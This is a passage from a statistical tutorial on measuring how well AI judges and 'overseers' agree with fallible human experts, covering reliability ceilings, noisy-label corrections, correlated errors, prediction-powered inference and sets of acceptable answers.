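In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that estimates from street photographs how safe a place feels. They collected 3,669 ratings of 494 photographs in Huddersfield, England. To estimate the ratings' reliability, they repeatedly split each photograph's ratings into two random halves and correlated the averages. The correlation was 0.356, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to a reliability of 2 × 0.356 ÷ 1.356 = 0.525 for the full set of ratings.

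The paper gives the ceiling as 0.737, but the square root of 0.525 is 0.725. The corrected correlation is 0.36 with either value. This is still weak, so noisy ratings are not the main reason for the system's poor agreement with people. Parkinson and colleagues add that the ceiling applies only to agreement with people like their participants, and that it is approximate because some photographs had about 64 ratings while most had around five.

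**Occupational judges.** Each response in Lyu and Thompson's data had only one rating, so they could not estimate the reliability of individual ratings. They instead estimated the reliability of each occupation's average rating by splitting the workers into two groups. The two groups' averages correlated at just 0.049, which gives a reliability of 0.093 and a ceiling of about 0.30, the square root of the reliability. Using 0.093 itself as the ceiling would make the fine-tuned model's 0.254 appear to be nearly three times the maximum. Lyu and Thompson warn against treating 0.30 as a universal ceiling, partly because the two groups had often rated different tasks within an occupation. Some of the apparent unreliability therefore comes from differences between tasks rather than between workers.

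**Speaking tests.** *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) compares automated scores for 130 recordings of people speaking English as a second language with the average scores of about 80 trained raters. The panel's average has a reliability of 0.979, so the theoretical maximum correlation with it is √0.979 = 0.99. The "single-human ceiling" in the title is the lower correlation between a single rater and the panel. Its expected value is √(R × R_k), where R is the reliability of one rater and R_k is that of the panel, which gives √(0.371 × 0.979) = 0.60 here. Uehara measured an average of 0.62.

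The system's 0.818 is well above the single-rater figure, but that figure is not a ceiling, because half of the raters scored above 0.73 and the best reached 0.88. The system also agreed with the panel better than 81% of the raters did, which is a more informative result. Its score was still well below 0.99, so noise in the panel's average explains almost none of the remaining gap.

*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) reports the same two benchmarks for ratings of how strongly people associate physical descriptions with a gender. The ratings were most consistent for associations with women and least consistent for associations with non-binary people, so the ceiling differs between the three gender categories. A model's raw correlation could be lower in one category only because the human ratings there are noisier.

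### Estimates above 1

A corrected correlation can be higher than 1, the maximum for a true correlation. The fine-tuned model's correlation of 0.254 with the occupation averages becomes 0.83 when we divide it by the unrounded ceiling, √0.093 = 0.305. But the reported interval for the split-half correlation runs from 0.010 to 0.087, which puts the ceiling between 0.14 and 0.40 and the corrected correlation between 0.63 and 1.8. With a reference this unreliable, we can learn almost nothing about the model from the correction.

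Uncertainty in the reliability estimate also matters at ordinary reliabilities. If the estimate of 0.64 in the first example came from two experts who marked 100 reports, its 95% interval would be about 0.51 to 0.74. The corrected correlation could then be between 0.65 and 0.79, even ignoring uncertainty in the observed 0.56.

Chance is only one possible cause of a value above 1. The researchers may have used the reliability of one expert when the reference was an average of several. They may also have used a statistic that tends to underestimate reliability. Del Giudice notes this tendency in Cronbach's α, a common measure of how consistently the parts of a test agree. Or the overseer may share the expert's errors, perhaps because it learned from that expert's marks. Reducing the result to 1 hides these problems. They can inflate a corrected value of 0.70 just as easily, but that value won't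 look suspicious.

### Narrow ranges of quality

Reliability depends on the reports as well as the experts. In the PRMSE example, the true scores had a variance of 0.64 and the errors a variance of 0.36. Suppose the same experts mark a set of reports that are more alike, with a true-score variance of 0.32. The experts are just as careful, so the error variance is still 0.36, but their reliability falls from 0.64 to 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.36) = 0.47.

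If the overseer's own errors stay the same size, its correlation with the true scores also drops, from 0.70 to 0.57, and its observed correlation drops from 0.56 to 0.39. Dividing 0.39 by the new ceiling of 0.69 correctly gives 0.57. If the researchers instead used the reliability of 0.64 from the more varied reports, they would get 0.49. Even the correct figure is not comparable with 0.70, because the correction removes the effect of the experts' errors but not the effect of choosing similar reports.

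This is a particular danger in studies that select only difficult or borderline work. Researchers should estimate reliability on a random sample of the items they score and report the spread of the marks.

### Reliability statistics that describe the items

Some common reliability statistics do not measure differences between experts or judges. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows this with KR-20, which measures how consistently the yes/no items on a checklist rank a set of responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged short science answers against ten-item checklists and gave usable verdicts on 180 of them. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

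KR-20 was only 0.52 because the checklist items had little to do with each other. Their average correlation was 0.098, and putting this into the Spearman–Brown formula with ten items gives 0.52. This is the formula we used for panels of experts, with checklist items in place of the experts. A judge that never erred would have scored the same, so the figure doesn't measure the judge's reliability. Haiku was wrong on only 4.72% of the checklist items, and its total scores correlated at 0.921 with the correct totals.

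The near-identical values were partly a coincidence. If the judge's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47, but the errors clustered in certain questions and responses, which brought KR-20 back up. The data also covered only 13 questions, too few to rule out a difference of 0.05. Zhu's simulations provide stronger evidence. With the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing how much the responses varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

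Using such a figure in Spearman's correction would be a serious mistake. The correct totals in this experiment contain no errors, so the ceiling is 1 and the correlation of 0.921 needs no correction. Dividing it by √0.5231 would give an impossible correlation of 1.27. Correcting for unreliable experts requires a reliability estimated from several experts marking the same work. Zhu suggests that researchers who have correct answers calculate the statistic on those answers as well as on the judge's. If the two values are similar, researchers can learn little about the judge from the statistic.

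### Why readings are not random errors

So far we have treated every difference between experts as random error, but differences in how they understand the task do not fit this model well. Suppose we ask experts to mark how good each report is. Half mark the soundness of the recommendation (reading A) and half mark the accuracy of the facts (reading B), all without error. The two kinds of mark have the same average and spread across the reports, and correlate at 0.28.

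Two randomly chosen experts share a reading half the time. Their average correlation is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.64, the same as in the first example, even though these experts make no errors. Spearman's correction would again use a ceiling of 0.80. The table shows the result for three overseers that also make no errors. The reference is either an expert drawn at random for each report or one expert who marks every report under reading A.

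| What the overseer marks | New expert for each report: observed | Corrected | One expert, reading A: observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness (A) | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Accuracy (B) | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| The average of A and B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The correction gives the right result only for the third overseer, because the "true score" in Spearman's model is now the average of the two readings, which no expert was trying to measure. An overseer that applies either reading perfectly gets a corrected correlation of 0.80 when the experts vary. When there is only one expert, it can get anything from 0.35 to 1.25, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

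The correction can also hide real mistakes. Suppose the expert marks correctly under reading A, and an overseer uses the same reading but makes enough errors that its marks correlate with the expert's at only 0.80. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.80 gives the overseer a perfect corrected correlation of 1.00.

Adding more experts would not solve the problem. As the panel grows, its average approaches the midpoint between the readings and its ceiling approaches 1. The overseer that marks soundness perfectly would still have a correlation of 0.80 with this average, and no one could tell why from the reliability figure. Similarly, the reliability of 0.979 in the speaking study means that another 80 raters would give almost the same averages, but the raters may still have meant different things by fluency.

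Whether this matters depends on what the study should estimate. The average is a sensible target for the street photographs, because a route planner wants to know how safe a place feels to people in general, and their impressions really do differ. It is a poor target for judging whether an overseer's mark is defensible, because averaging two defensible marks can produce one that neither reading supports.

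Experts can also share errors unrelated to ambiguity. Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, studied ratings of classroom teaching, on which even expert raters had very low reliability. By standard measures, one family of language models looked better than humans on every task. Methods that allowed for the unreliable ratings revealed spurious correlations and racial biases in both the models' and the humans' ratings. Spearman's correction would make such a model look better still, because it assumes that the human errors are random and that the model does not share them. Hardy still found tasks where these models could cut human costs by 80% while reducing bias.

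If experts have marked the same reports twice, researchers can use generalizability theory, which Del Giudice also covers, to divide the variation in marks among its sources. Suppose that experts' marks correlate at 0.90 with their own earlier marks and at 0.64 with each other's. About 10% of the variance then comes from slips and about 26% from lasting differences between experts. The observed correlation of 0.56 now has two possible corrections:

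- Dividing by √0.90 gives 0.59, the estimated correlation with the marks this expert would give without slips.
- Dividing by √0.64 gives 0.70, the estimated correlation with the average view of all qualified experts.

The 26% can include both different readings and gaps in knowledge. If the experts' explanations reveal two reasonable readings, the experts can mark a sample of reports separately under each. An analyst can then apply Spearman's correction within each reading, where the remaining differences between experts are more likely to be random errors.

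## Correcting right-or-wrong verdicts for reference error

Suppose now that every item has exactly one correct verdict and that the expert sometimes gets it wrong. In most of our earlier examples, experts made no mistakes but could give different sound answers. Here, every mismatch means that the overseer or the expert made a mistake, and we need to determine which.

The expert can be less accurate than the overseer being measured. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that labels from email users or outside adjudicators had higher error rates than the best spam filters, even when those filters had been trained on the same kind of labels.

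### The basic correction

Take a verdict with two options, such as accepting or rejecting a report. Let a be the overseer's true accuracy, r the expert's accuracy and p the overseer's measured accuracy. The two verdicts match if both are right, and also if both are wrong, because there is only one wrong verdict to give. If the overseer and the expert make their mistakes independently,

p = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

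Solving for a gives

a = (p + r − 1) ÷ (2r − 1).

The table applies this to an overseer that matches the expert on 78% of reports.

| Expert's accuracy | Overseer's corrected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 78% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 80% | 97% |
| 75% | 106% |

The last figure is impossible. If mistakes are independent, even a perfect overseer would match a 75% accurate expert on only 75% of reports. A measured accuracy of 78% means the expert is more than 75% accurate, the overseer and expert make some of the same mistakes, or chance raised their agreement in this sample.

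The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by 2r − 1. With 200 reports and a 90% accurate expert, the 95% interval around the corrected accuracy of 85% runs from about 78% to 92%. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, measure this loss of precision by how many imperfectly labelled items it takes to match one perfectly labelled item. They find that the number can be surprisingly low for realistic error rates. It is about 2.1 in our example, but rises to about 15 if the expert is only 80% accurate and the measured accuracy is still 78%.

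### Inferring the expert's accuracy from agreement

Researchers rarely know r, but they can estimate it if two experts judge the same items. If both have accuracy r and make mistakes independently, their agreement is

g = r² + (1 − r)², so r = (1 + √(2g − 1)) ÷ 2.

Agreement of 82% gives √0.64 = 0.8 and therefore r = 0.90. (The equation has a second solution, 0.10, which we reject by assuming that experts do better than chance.)

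This estimate assumes that the experts make mistakes independently, which their agreement rate alone cannot confirm. Two experts who are each 80% accurate will also agree on 82% of items if they make the same mistake on 11% of them. The overseer's corrected accuracy would then be 97%, not 85%. Shared mistakes make the experts look more accurate than they are, so the correction is too small.

The 82% is also subject to sampling error. If it came from 100 items, its 95% interval is roughly 74% to 90%, and that uncertainty alone means the overseer's corrected accuracy could be anywhere from 81% to 90%.

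### Lehner's method for several experts and categories

Lehner (2015), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, extends this reasoning to several experts and more than two categories. The method is meant for systems that may be more accurate than the people checking them, and it has four steps:

1. Estimate the experts' accuracy from how often pairs of them agree.
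2. Estimate how common each category is, allowing for the experts' mistakes.
3. For each item, use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each category is correct, given the experts' answers.
4. Group items by the probability of their most likely category. In each group, work out how accurate the system must be to match that category as often as it does, then average across the groups.

With two categories, the last step is our basic correction with the probability of the most likely category in place of r.

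In Lehner's example, four experts sort ten items into four categories, and pairs of them agree a third of the time, which implies that each expert is right half the time. For one item, three experts choose category C and the fourth chooses D, which makes C 86% likely to be correct. The system's estimated accuracy is 73%, well above the experts' 50%.

Lehner proves that three common assumptions can all hold only if experts behave as though they are all equally accurate on every item and all wrong answers are equally likely. The assumptions are that each item has one correct category, that experts answer independently, and that expected agreement rises with expected accuracy.

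Real experts will not meet these conditions, so Lehner simulated cases where the conditions fail. With five categories, 200 items and three experts who were each 60% accurate, the estimates were consistently within ten points of the truth when the conditions held. When experts and items varied, the estimates for good systems were too low. A system that was right 90% of the time was estimated to be right about 60% of the time when the experts averaged 40% accuracy. Unequal difficulty and predictable mistakes raised the experts' agreement, which made them look more reliable than they were.

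An estimate that errs low is fairly safe for oversight. But the simulated systems had not learned from the experts, and a system that has learned their mistakes could look better than it is.

### Bounds when mistakes are not independent

We can drop the assumption of independence if we accept a range instead of a single figure. Suppose again that the expert is right on 90% of reports and the overseer matches the expert on 78%. Let x be the share of reports that both get wrong. Then:

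- They are both right on 0.78 − x of the reports.
- The overseer is right and the expert wrong on 0.10 − x.
- The overseer's accuracy is the sum of these, 0.88 − 2x.

The expert is wrong on 10% of reports, so x must be between 0 and 0.10, which puts the overseer's accuracy between 68% and 88%.

| Share of reports that both get wrong | Overseer's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 1.5% (independent mistakes) | 85% |
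| 5% | 78% |
| 10% (the overseer repeats every expert mistake) | 68% |

The same reasoning explains the impossible 106%. If the expert is 75% accurate, the overseer and expert must both be wrong on at least 3% of reports, and the overseer's accuracy is between 53% and 97%.

Knowing how often the overseer is right on the reports the expert got wrong will narrow these bounds, but more data will not. If the overseer gets exactly half of those reports right, its measured accuracy equals its true accuracy. If it gets more than half right, measured accuracy is too low, and true accuracy is between 78% and 88%. If it usually repeats the expert's mistake, measured accuracy is too high, and true accuracy is between 68% and 78%.

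Medical statisticians face the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect one. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives the narrowest possible bounds on the new test's performance and shows how they tighten if the two tests tend to "wrongly agree". *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) considers a reference that combines two tests, and separates the bias due to the reference's own errors from the bias due to dependence between the tests. The first nearly always makes the new test look worse, while the second can push the result either way, so the two can add up or cancel out.

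### Why overseers and experts share mistakes

An AI overseer may have learned from the same textbooks as the expert, or from verdicts by that expert or the expert's colleagues. A human overseer may look up a doubtful claim in the source that misled the expert. Either may hold a misconception common in the profession. By contrast, typing errors in an answer key are unlikely to match an overseer's mistakes.

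The best measurements we have of correlated errors compare AI judges with each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, even when they came from different companies.

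*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between judges' errors. All nine judges disagreed with the reference label on 51 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. But some of those 51 labels may be wrong or ambiguous, which would make the judges appear to share more mistakes than they do.

Neither study measures the relevant correlation, between an overseer and an expert. With even a modest correlation of 0.21, the overseer's true accuracy in our example would be about 79%, so nearly all of the correction from 78% to 85% would be unjustified.

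Researchers can measure the overlap directly by having a stronger panel check a random sample of the expert's verdicts. The sample should include verdicts that the overseer agreed with, because checking only disagreements would miss any mistakes the two share. Without a stronger panel, *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) suggests comparing estimates from different groups of three classifiers. In its experiments, error correlations were small when the groups' estimates were consistent and large when they weren't.

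### Certifying that a model is more accurate than people

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, use bounds to test whether a model is more accurate than the average person who labelled the data. They prove two results:

- The annotators' average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement, if one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. The average includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves.
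- A model's true accuracy is at least its measured accuracy, if the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one on items that the reference gets wrong.

If the lower bound on the model's accuracy is higher than the upper bound on the annotators' accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. Xu and colleagues also use an approximate upper bound that leaves out self-agreement.

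| Task | Upper bound for people | Approximate upper bound | Best model's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| Sentiment on a five-point scale | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

The best models passed on two of the three tasks. With the approximate bound and an allowance for sampling error, the confidence that the model beat the average person was 62% for two-way sentiment and over 99.9% for the sentence task.

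The approximate bound can fail when annotators differ in skill. If one annotator is always right and another is right 70% of the time, they agree on 70% of items, so the bound is √0.7, or about 84%. Their average accuracy is 85%, which is above the bound.

A more serious concern is that the models' mistakes may resemble those in the human labels. Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers, finding the most common colour and the most common shape in an image. When the combined human labels were wrong on the shape task, their stronger model was right 89.5% of the time. But those models had trained on computer-generated images, while language models often learn from human labels, including their systematic mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few true labels to check the assumptions on each new task.

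### Unequal error rates

So far we have used one accuracy figure for each judge. But approving a flawed report and rejecting a sound one are different mistakes, and most judges make one more often than the other.

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 reports, of which 800 are sound. The expert accepts 95% of the sound reports and 20% of the flawed ones, and the overseer accepts 90% and 30% respectively. If their mistakes are independent within each group, the expected verdicts are as follows.

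| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepts | 696 | 84 |
| Overseer rejects | 104 | 116 |

Scoring the overseer against the expert exaggerates its most dangerous fault.

| | Scored against the expert | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reports that the overseer accepts | 87% | 90% |
| Flawed reports that the overseer accepts | 42% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | 81.2% | 86% |

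The expert wrongly rejects 40 sound reports and wrongly accepts 40 flawed ones, so the expert accepts the right number of reports, 800. But the overseer's apparent rate of accepting flawed work is still much too high, because 40 of the 200 reports the expert rejected are sound.

We can undo this if we know the expert's two error rates. Let u be the share of all reports that are sound and accepted by the overseer, and v the share that are flawed and accepted by the overseer. Then

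0.95u + 0.20v = 0.696 and 0.05u + 0.80v = 0.084,

which gives u = 0.72 and v = 0.06. The share of reports that are sound is (0.80 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.80. The overseer therefore accepts 0.72 ÷ 0.80 = 90% of sound reports and 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 30% of flawed ones.

The basic correction would give 87.1% instead of 86%, even using the correct figure of 92% for the expert's overall accuracy. Both judges do worse on flawed reports, so their mistakes are correlated across the whole set even though they are independent within each group.

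### Correcting the judge or correcting what it measures

Researchers also use a similar formula for a different purpose, to estimate how much of an AI system's work is sound. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If a judge accepts a share s of sound work and f of flawed work, and accepts a share q overall, the share of work that is sound is

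θ = (q − f) ÷ (s − f).

This corrects a prevalence estimate for the judge's mistakes and takes the judge's rates, s and f, as known. In the previous example, we estimated s and f and corrected them for the expert's mistakes. That correction has to come first, because errors in s and f carry over into every later estimate.

Suppose the same overseer now judges a weaker system whose reports are sound 60% of the time. It accepts 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 66% of them. With the overseer's true rates, the formula gives the correct share, (0.66 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 60%. With the rates measured against the expert, it gives (0.66 − 0.42) ÷ 0.45 = 53%. The measured rates depended partly on how much of the first system's work was sound, so they do not apply to the second.

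Even the overseer's true error rates may change from one system to another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates depend on what it reads and generally cannot be carried over from one agent to another. It recommends correcting an agent's score only when the calibration data cover that agent, and otherwise reporting a range.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked when an AI judge saves human effort in an audit. Eight models judged each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, making 56 pairs for each of two question sets. The researchers calculated how many human labels it would take to calibrate each judge, and compared that with how many it would take if people checked a random sample of answers directly. Using a judge took fewer labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs on text questions and in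 none on questions with images.

The important quantity is the gap between s and f, which can be small even when accuracy is high. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but about 80.5% of those answers were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have done almost as well. Calibrating Sonnet here would take about four times as many human labels as a direct check. These comparisons leave out the effort of finding enough correct and incorrect answers for calibration, so real savings would be smaller still.

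The experiments treated answer keys as correct, but an appendix extends the formulas to fallible human checkers. Choi and colleagues show that auditing more outputs does not eliminate uncertainty about the checkers' error rates. If those rates are unknown, one human label per output is generally not enough to determine a system's accuracy.

### Several raters and no answer key

With three or more raters, researchers can estimate everyone's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. To see how, we can rewrite the basic formula as

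2p − 1 = (2a − 1)(2r − 1).

Suppose an overseer agrees with Expert 1 on 78% of items and with Expert 2 on 71%, while the experts agree with each other on 74%. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.56, 0.42 and 0.48. Then

(2a − 1)² = 0.56 × 0.42 ÷ 0.48 = 0.49,

so 2a − 1 = 0.7 and the overseer's accuracy is 85%. The same calculation gives 90% for Expert 1 and 80% for Expert 2, so we no longer have to assume that experts are equally good.

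Latent-class models generalise this idea. The best known is Dawid and Skene's (1979). *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes it as estimating how common each true label is and a table of error rates for each judge. The model assumes that judges' verdicts are independent given an item's true label. For yes/no verdicts, two judges provide three independent proportions, which are too few to determine the five unknowns (one prevalence and two error rates for each judge). Three judges provide seven proportions for seven unknowns.

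When two AI overseers share mistakes, the three-way calculation can rank them above a more accurate expert. Suppose each overseer is 80% accurate but both are wrong on the same 15% of items, so they agree with each other 90% of the time. An expert who is 90% accurate and makes independent mistakes agrees with each of them 74% of the time. The calculation treats the overseers' shared answers as correct, so it estimates their accuracy at 95% and the expert's at 77%.

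Asking one model the same question many times does not create independent raters either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between repeated answers for every model and prompt it examined. A standard latent-class model that ignored these correlations gave biased and overconfident estimates. The paper adds one parameter for this correlation, but that parameter does not account for mistakes that an overseer shares with an expert.

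### What prediction-powered inference estimates

Prediction-powered inference combines a large set of cheap AI verdicts with a small set of human ones. An AI judge evaluates everything and an expert labels a random sample. The estimate is

the judge's average on the unlabelled items − the average of (judge's verdict − expert's verdict) on the labelled items.

If the judge is too generous, it will also be too generous on the labelled sample, and the second term removes the excess. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased even when the judge is biased. However, it is an unbiased estimate of the average human label, which is correct only if the humans are right.

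For the weaker AI system above, the methods give the following results in a very large sample.

| Method | Estimated share of sound reports |
|---|---|
| Count the overseer's acceptances | 66% |
| Count the expert's acceptances | 65% |
| Prediction-powered inference, with the expert's labels | 65% |
| Rogan–Gladen, with rates measured against the expert on the first system | 53% |
| Rogan–Gladen, with the overseer's true rates | 60% |
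| True share | 60% |

As designed, prediction-powered inference reproduces the expert's 65%. Adding more labels from the same expert would make this figure more precise without bringing it closer to 60%. Researchers can also use the method to estimate an overseer's measured accuracy (how often the overseer matches the expert) more cheaply, but they still need to correct the result for the expert's errors.

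Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples, which is a good reason to prefer it when the human labels are sound. They treat the human labels as the truth, so they do not compare the methods when those labels are faulty.

Repairing the reference requires better labels for at least some items. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a two-stage correction. Human coders label a random sample, and an adjudicator reviews a random subset of it. The adjudicated items correct the coders' labels, and the corrected labels then correct the AI's. In their experiments, the typical error was 10–17% smaller than with the adjudicated labels alone, provided the coders' labels contained useful information.

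Every item in the sample, including those on which the coders agree, must have a known, non-zero chance of being adjudicated, so that the correction also covers mistakes the coders share.

*Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) offers another approach that needs no perfect labels. It uses several possibly incorrect annotations for each item, but it relies on assumptions that random sampling cannot guarantee, so researchers have to check them.

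### Why the formulas fail on ambiguous items

All of these methods assume that each item has one correct answer. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* states the usual premise that if labels conflict, "at least one of them must be incorrect", but both may be correct on an ambiguous item.

In a yes-or-no version of the 200-report example, the only question is whether each report's conclusion is supported. Experts again make no mistakes and split evenly on the 60 ambiguous reports. The overseer is right on 126 of the 140 clear reports, and either verdict is defensible on the other 60, so its defensible-answer rate is (126 + 60) ÷ 200 = 93%.

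The overseer matches the expert on 126 + 30 = 156 reports, or 78%, and two experts agree on 85%, as before. With these figures, the formulas give an expert accuracy of (1 + √0.70) ÷ 2 = 92% and an overseer accuracy of 83%. But the experts made no errors, and the overseer's true accuracy is almost ten points higher than this estimate.

The result also depends on which reading the overseer prefers, as the next table shows for the earlier 80/20 split among experts. The experts agree 90.4% of the time, which implies that they are 95% accurate.

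| Verdict the overseer gives on ambiguous reports | Measured accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Defensible-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner one | 87.0% | 91% | 93% |
| Chooses as experts do | 83.4% | 87% | 93% |
| Always the rarer one | 69.0% | 71% | 93% |

A latent-class model would have the same problem. It would tend to treat the more common reading as the true label and assign a high error rate to any expert who consistently preferred the other. Adjudication doesn't solve this if the adjudicator has to choose a single verdict. Chew and Williams acknowledge that for subjective tasks, their "truth" is the label that the adjudication procedure would assign.

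The formulas are still useful for items on which experts have established that only one answer is defensible. The experts always agree on the 140 clear reports, so the formulas correctly give them an error rate of zero, and the overseer's accuracy is 126 ÷ 140 = 90%. If the experts did make mistakes on these reports, researchers would have to estimate their error rate from these reports alone, because disagreements on the 60 ambiguous reports provide no evidence about it. The ambiguous reports need a reference that accepts more than one answer.

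## Crediting any defensible answer

An acceptable set lists every answer that earns credit on an item. Of the 200 reports, the 140 clear ones would each have one answer in their set, and the 60 ambiguous ones would each have two. The overseer's score would then rise from 76.5% to 90%, the true rate at which it gives defensible answers. In practice, researchers don't start with the correct sets. They may penalise sound judgement by leaving out a defensible answer, or reward a mistake by including a wrong one.

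### Building the sets

Researchers can build acceptable sets in five steps:

1. Collect every distinct answer that the experts and the overseers gave to an item. If the item offers a short list of options, use the whole list.
2. Remove anything that shows who gave each answer, and put all the answers in the same format.
3. Ask several experts to accept or reject each answer independently and to state the reading under which they accept it. Nobody judges their own answer.
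4. Admit answers under a rule chosen before anyone sees the scores.
5. Rescore every overseer and every expert against the finished sets.

If the instructions require one reading, experts should accept only answers that fit it. Researchers need to rescore every overseer, because adding only one overseer's answers would leave equally sound answers from the others marked wrong. If an overseer tested later gives new answers, the experts have to review them before anyone scores it.

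Two projects from 2020 used early versions of this procedure. *AMBIGQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) built sets of acceptable answers for 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. One person asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, which could mean its London premiere (4 November 2001) or its release in cinemas (16 November). For each test question, two workers separately searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer and rewrote the question to fit each one. If their lists differed at all, a third worker reviewed both and kept the valid answers. More than half of the test questions had several valid answers.

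People agreed much more on whether an answer was valid than on which answers to propose. When Min and colleagues scored the first two workers' lists against each other, F1 was 60.8 out of 100. But every proposed answer passed review for 76% of questions, and when the researchers checked 50 reviewed questions themselves, their F1 against the workers was 89.0. This is a good reason to have experts judge a pool of answers rather than rely on each expert to think of every answer.

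Min and colleagues also suggest that the original key, which listed one answer even for ambiguous questions, may substantially underestimate performance. The best models scored about 42% on that key. In a sample of 50 questions, 20 had only one valid answer, and Min and colleagues' model got 13 of those right (65%). This evidence is thin, since 20 questions are very few and questions with one answer may simply be easier.

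AmbigQA's scoring rewards complete lists of answers, so a model that gives one of two valid answers gets only partial credit. An overseer usually has to give one verdict, so any answer in the set should earn full credit.

In the other project, Beyer and colleagues relabelled ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to test image classifiers. A photograph of a desk may show both a keyboard and a mouse, but the original key lists only one object. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), raters accepted or rejected labels that a set of models had proposed. For ReImageNet, a newer relabelling, people marked every noticeable object from scratch.

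The two relabellings agree on only 86% of images about whether the original label is right. The first implies that 15.7% of the original labels are wrong, and the second implies 11.1%. The set of acceptable answers therefore depends on how researchers build it. If all the candidates come from models, for example, the set will omit any valid answer that no model proposed.

### Choosing an admission rule

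Suppose three experts review the overseer's answer to each of the 200 reports. Of the 180 defensible answers, 153 fit a reading that most experts share and 27 fit a rarer one. Each expert independently accepts 90% of the answers under the common reading, 40% of those under the rarer reading, and 10% of the 20 wrong answers. The table shows the share of each group that would enter the acceptable sets under four rules. In the last row, an adjudicator settles split votes by judging each answer under its stated reading, and is right 95% of the time.

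| Admission rule | Common reading | Rarer reading | Wrong answers | Overseer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single expert decides | 90% | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| At least one of three accepts | 99.9% | 78% | 27% | 90% |
| A majority of three accepts | 97% | 35% | 3% | 79% |
| An adjudicator settles split votes | 99% | 75% | 1% | 86% |

Crediting any answer that at least one expert accepts gives the correct score of 90%, but partly by accident. This rule credits about five wrong answers and rejects about six defensible ones, and these errors nearly cancel out.

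A majority vote keeps out nearly all wrong answers, but it also rejects most answers under the rarer reading, the ones acceptable sets are meant to protect. A larger panel would make this worse, because with hundreds of experts, a majority would reject every answer that only 40% of them accept.

Adjudication works best here, but only because we assumed that the adjudicator sets aside their own preferred reading. An adjudicator who voted like any other expert would produce the same results as the majority rule. Asking reviewers to state their reading helps, because the adjudicator can then check whether that reading is reasonable and whether the answer is correct under it.

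The same work scores from 75% to 90% in this table depending on the rule, so researchers who choose the rule after seeing the results can pick whichever of these scores they prefer.

### Partial credit

Researchers can avoid a cutoff by giving each answer credit equal to the share of experts who accept it. An answer that 51% of experts accept then earns only slightly more than one that 49% accept. With a large panel, our overseer would score

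(153 × 0.9 + 27 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.1) ÷ 200 = 75%.

This equals its expected score when a single expert decides, but it varies less by chance. Partial credit of this kind therefore estimates how often a randomly drawn expert would accept the overseer's answer, which is useful if the overseer's verdicts will go to many different clients. It is a poor estimate of the defensible-answer rate, because a sound answer under the rarer reading earns only 0.4. If the weights are the shares of experts who give each answer as their first choice, the score equals the agreement with a randomly drawn expert that we calculated earlier.

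Another option is a low cutoff. In VQA v2, a test that asks questions about images, ten people answer each question. According to Guo, the test's rule is that a model's answer passes if at least three of them gave it, so up to three different answers can pass. For 19% of a sample of 50,000 questions, fewer than half of the ten people gave the official answer. Scoring against the official answer alone would reject many answers that have similar support.

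### How leniency rewards guessing

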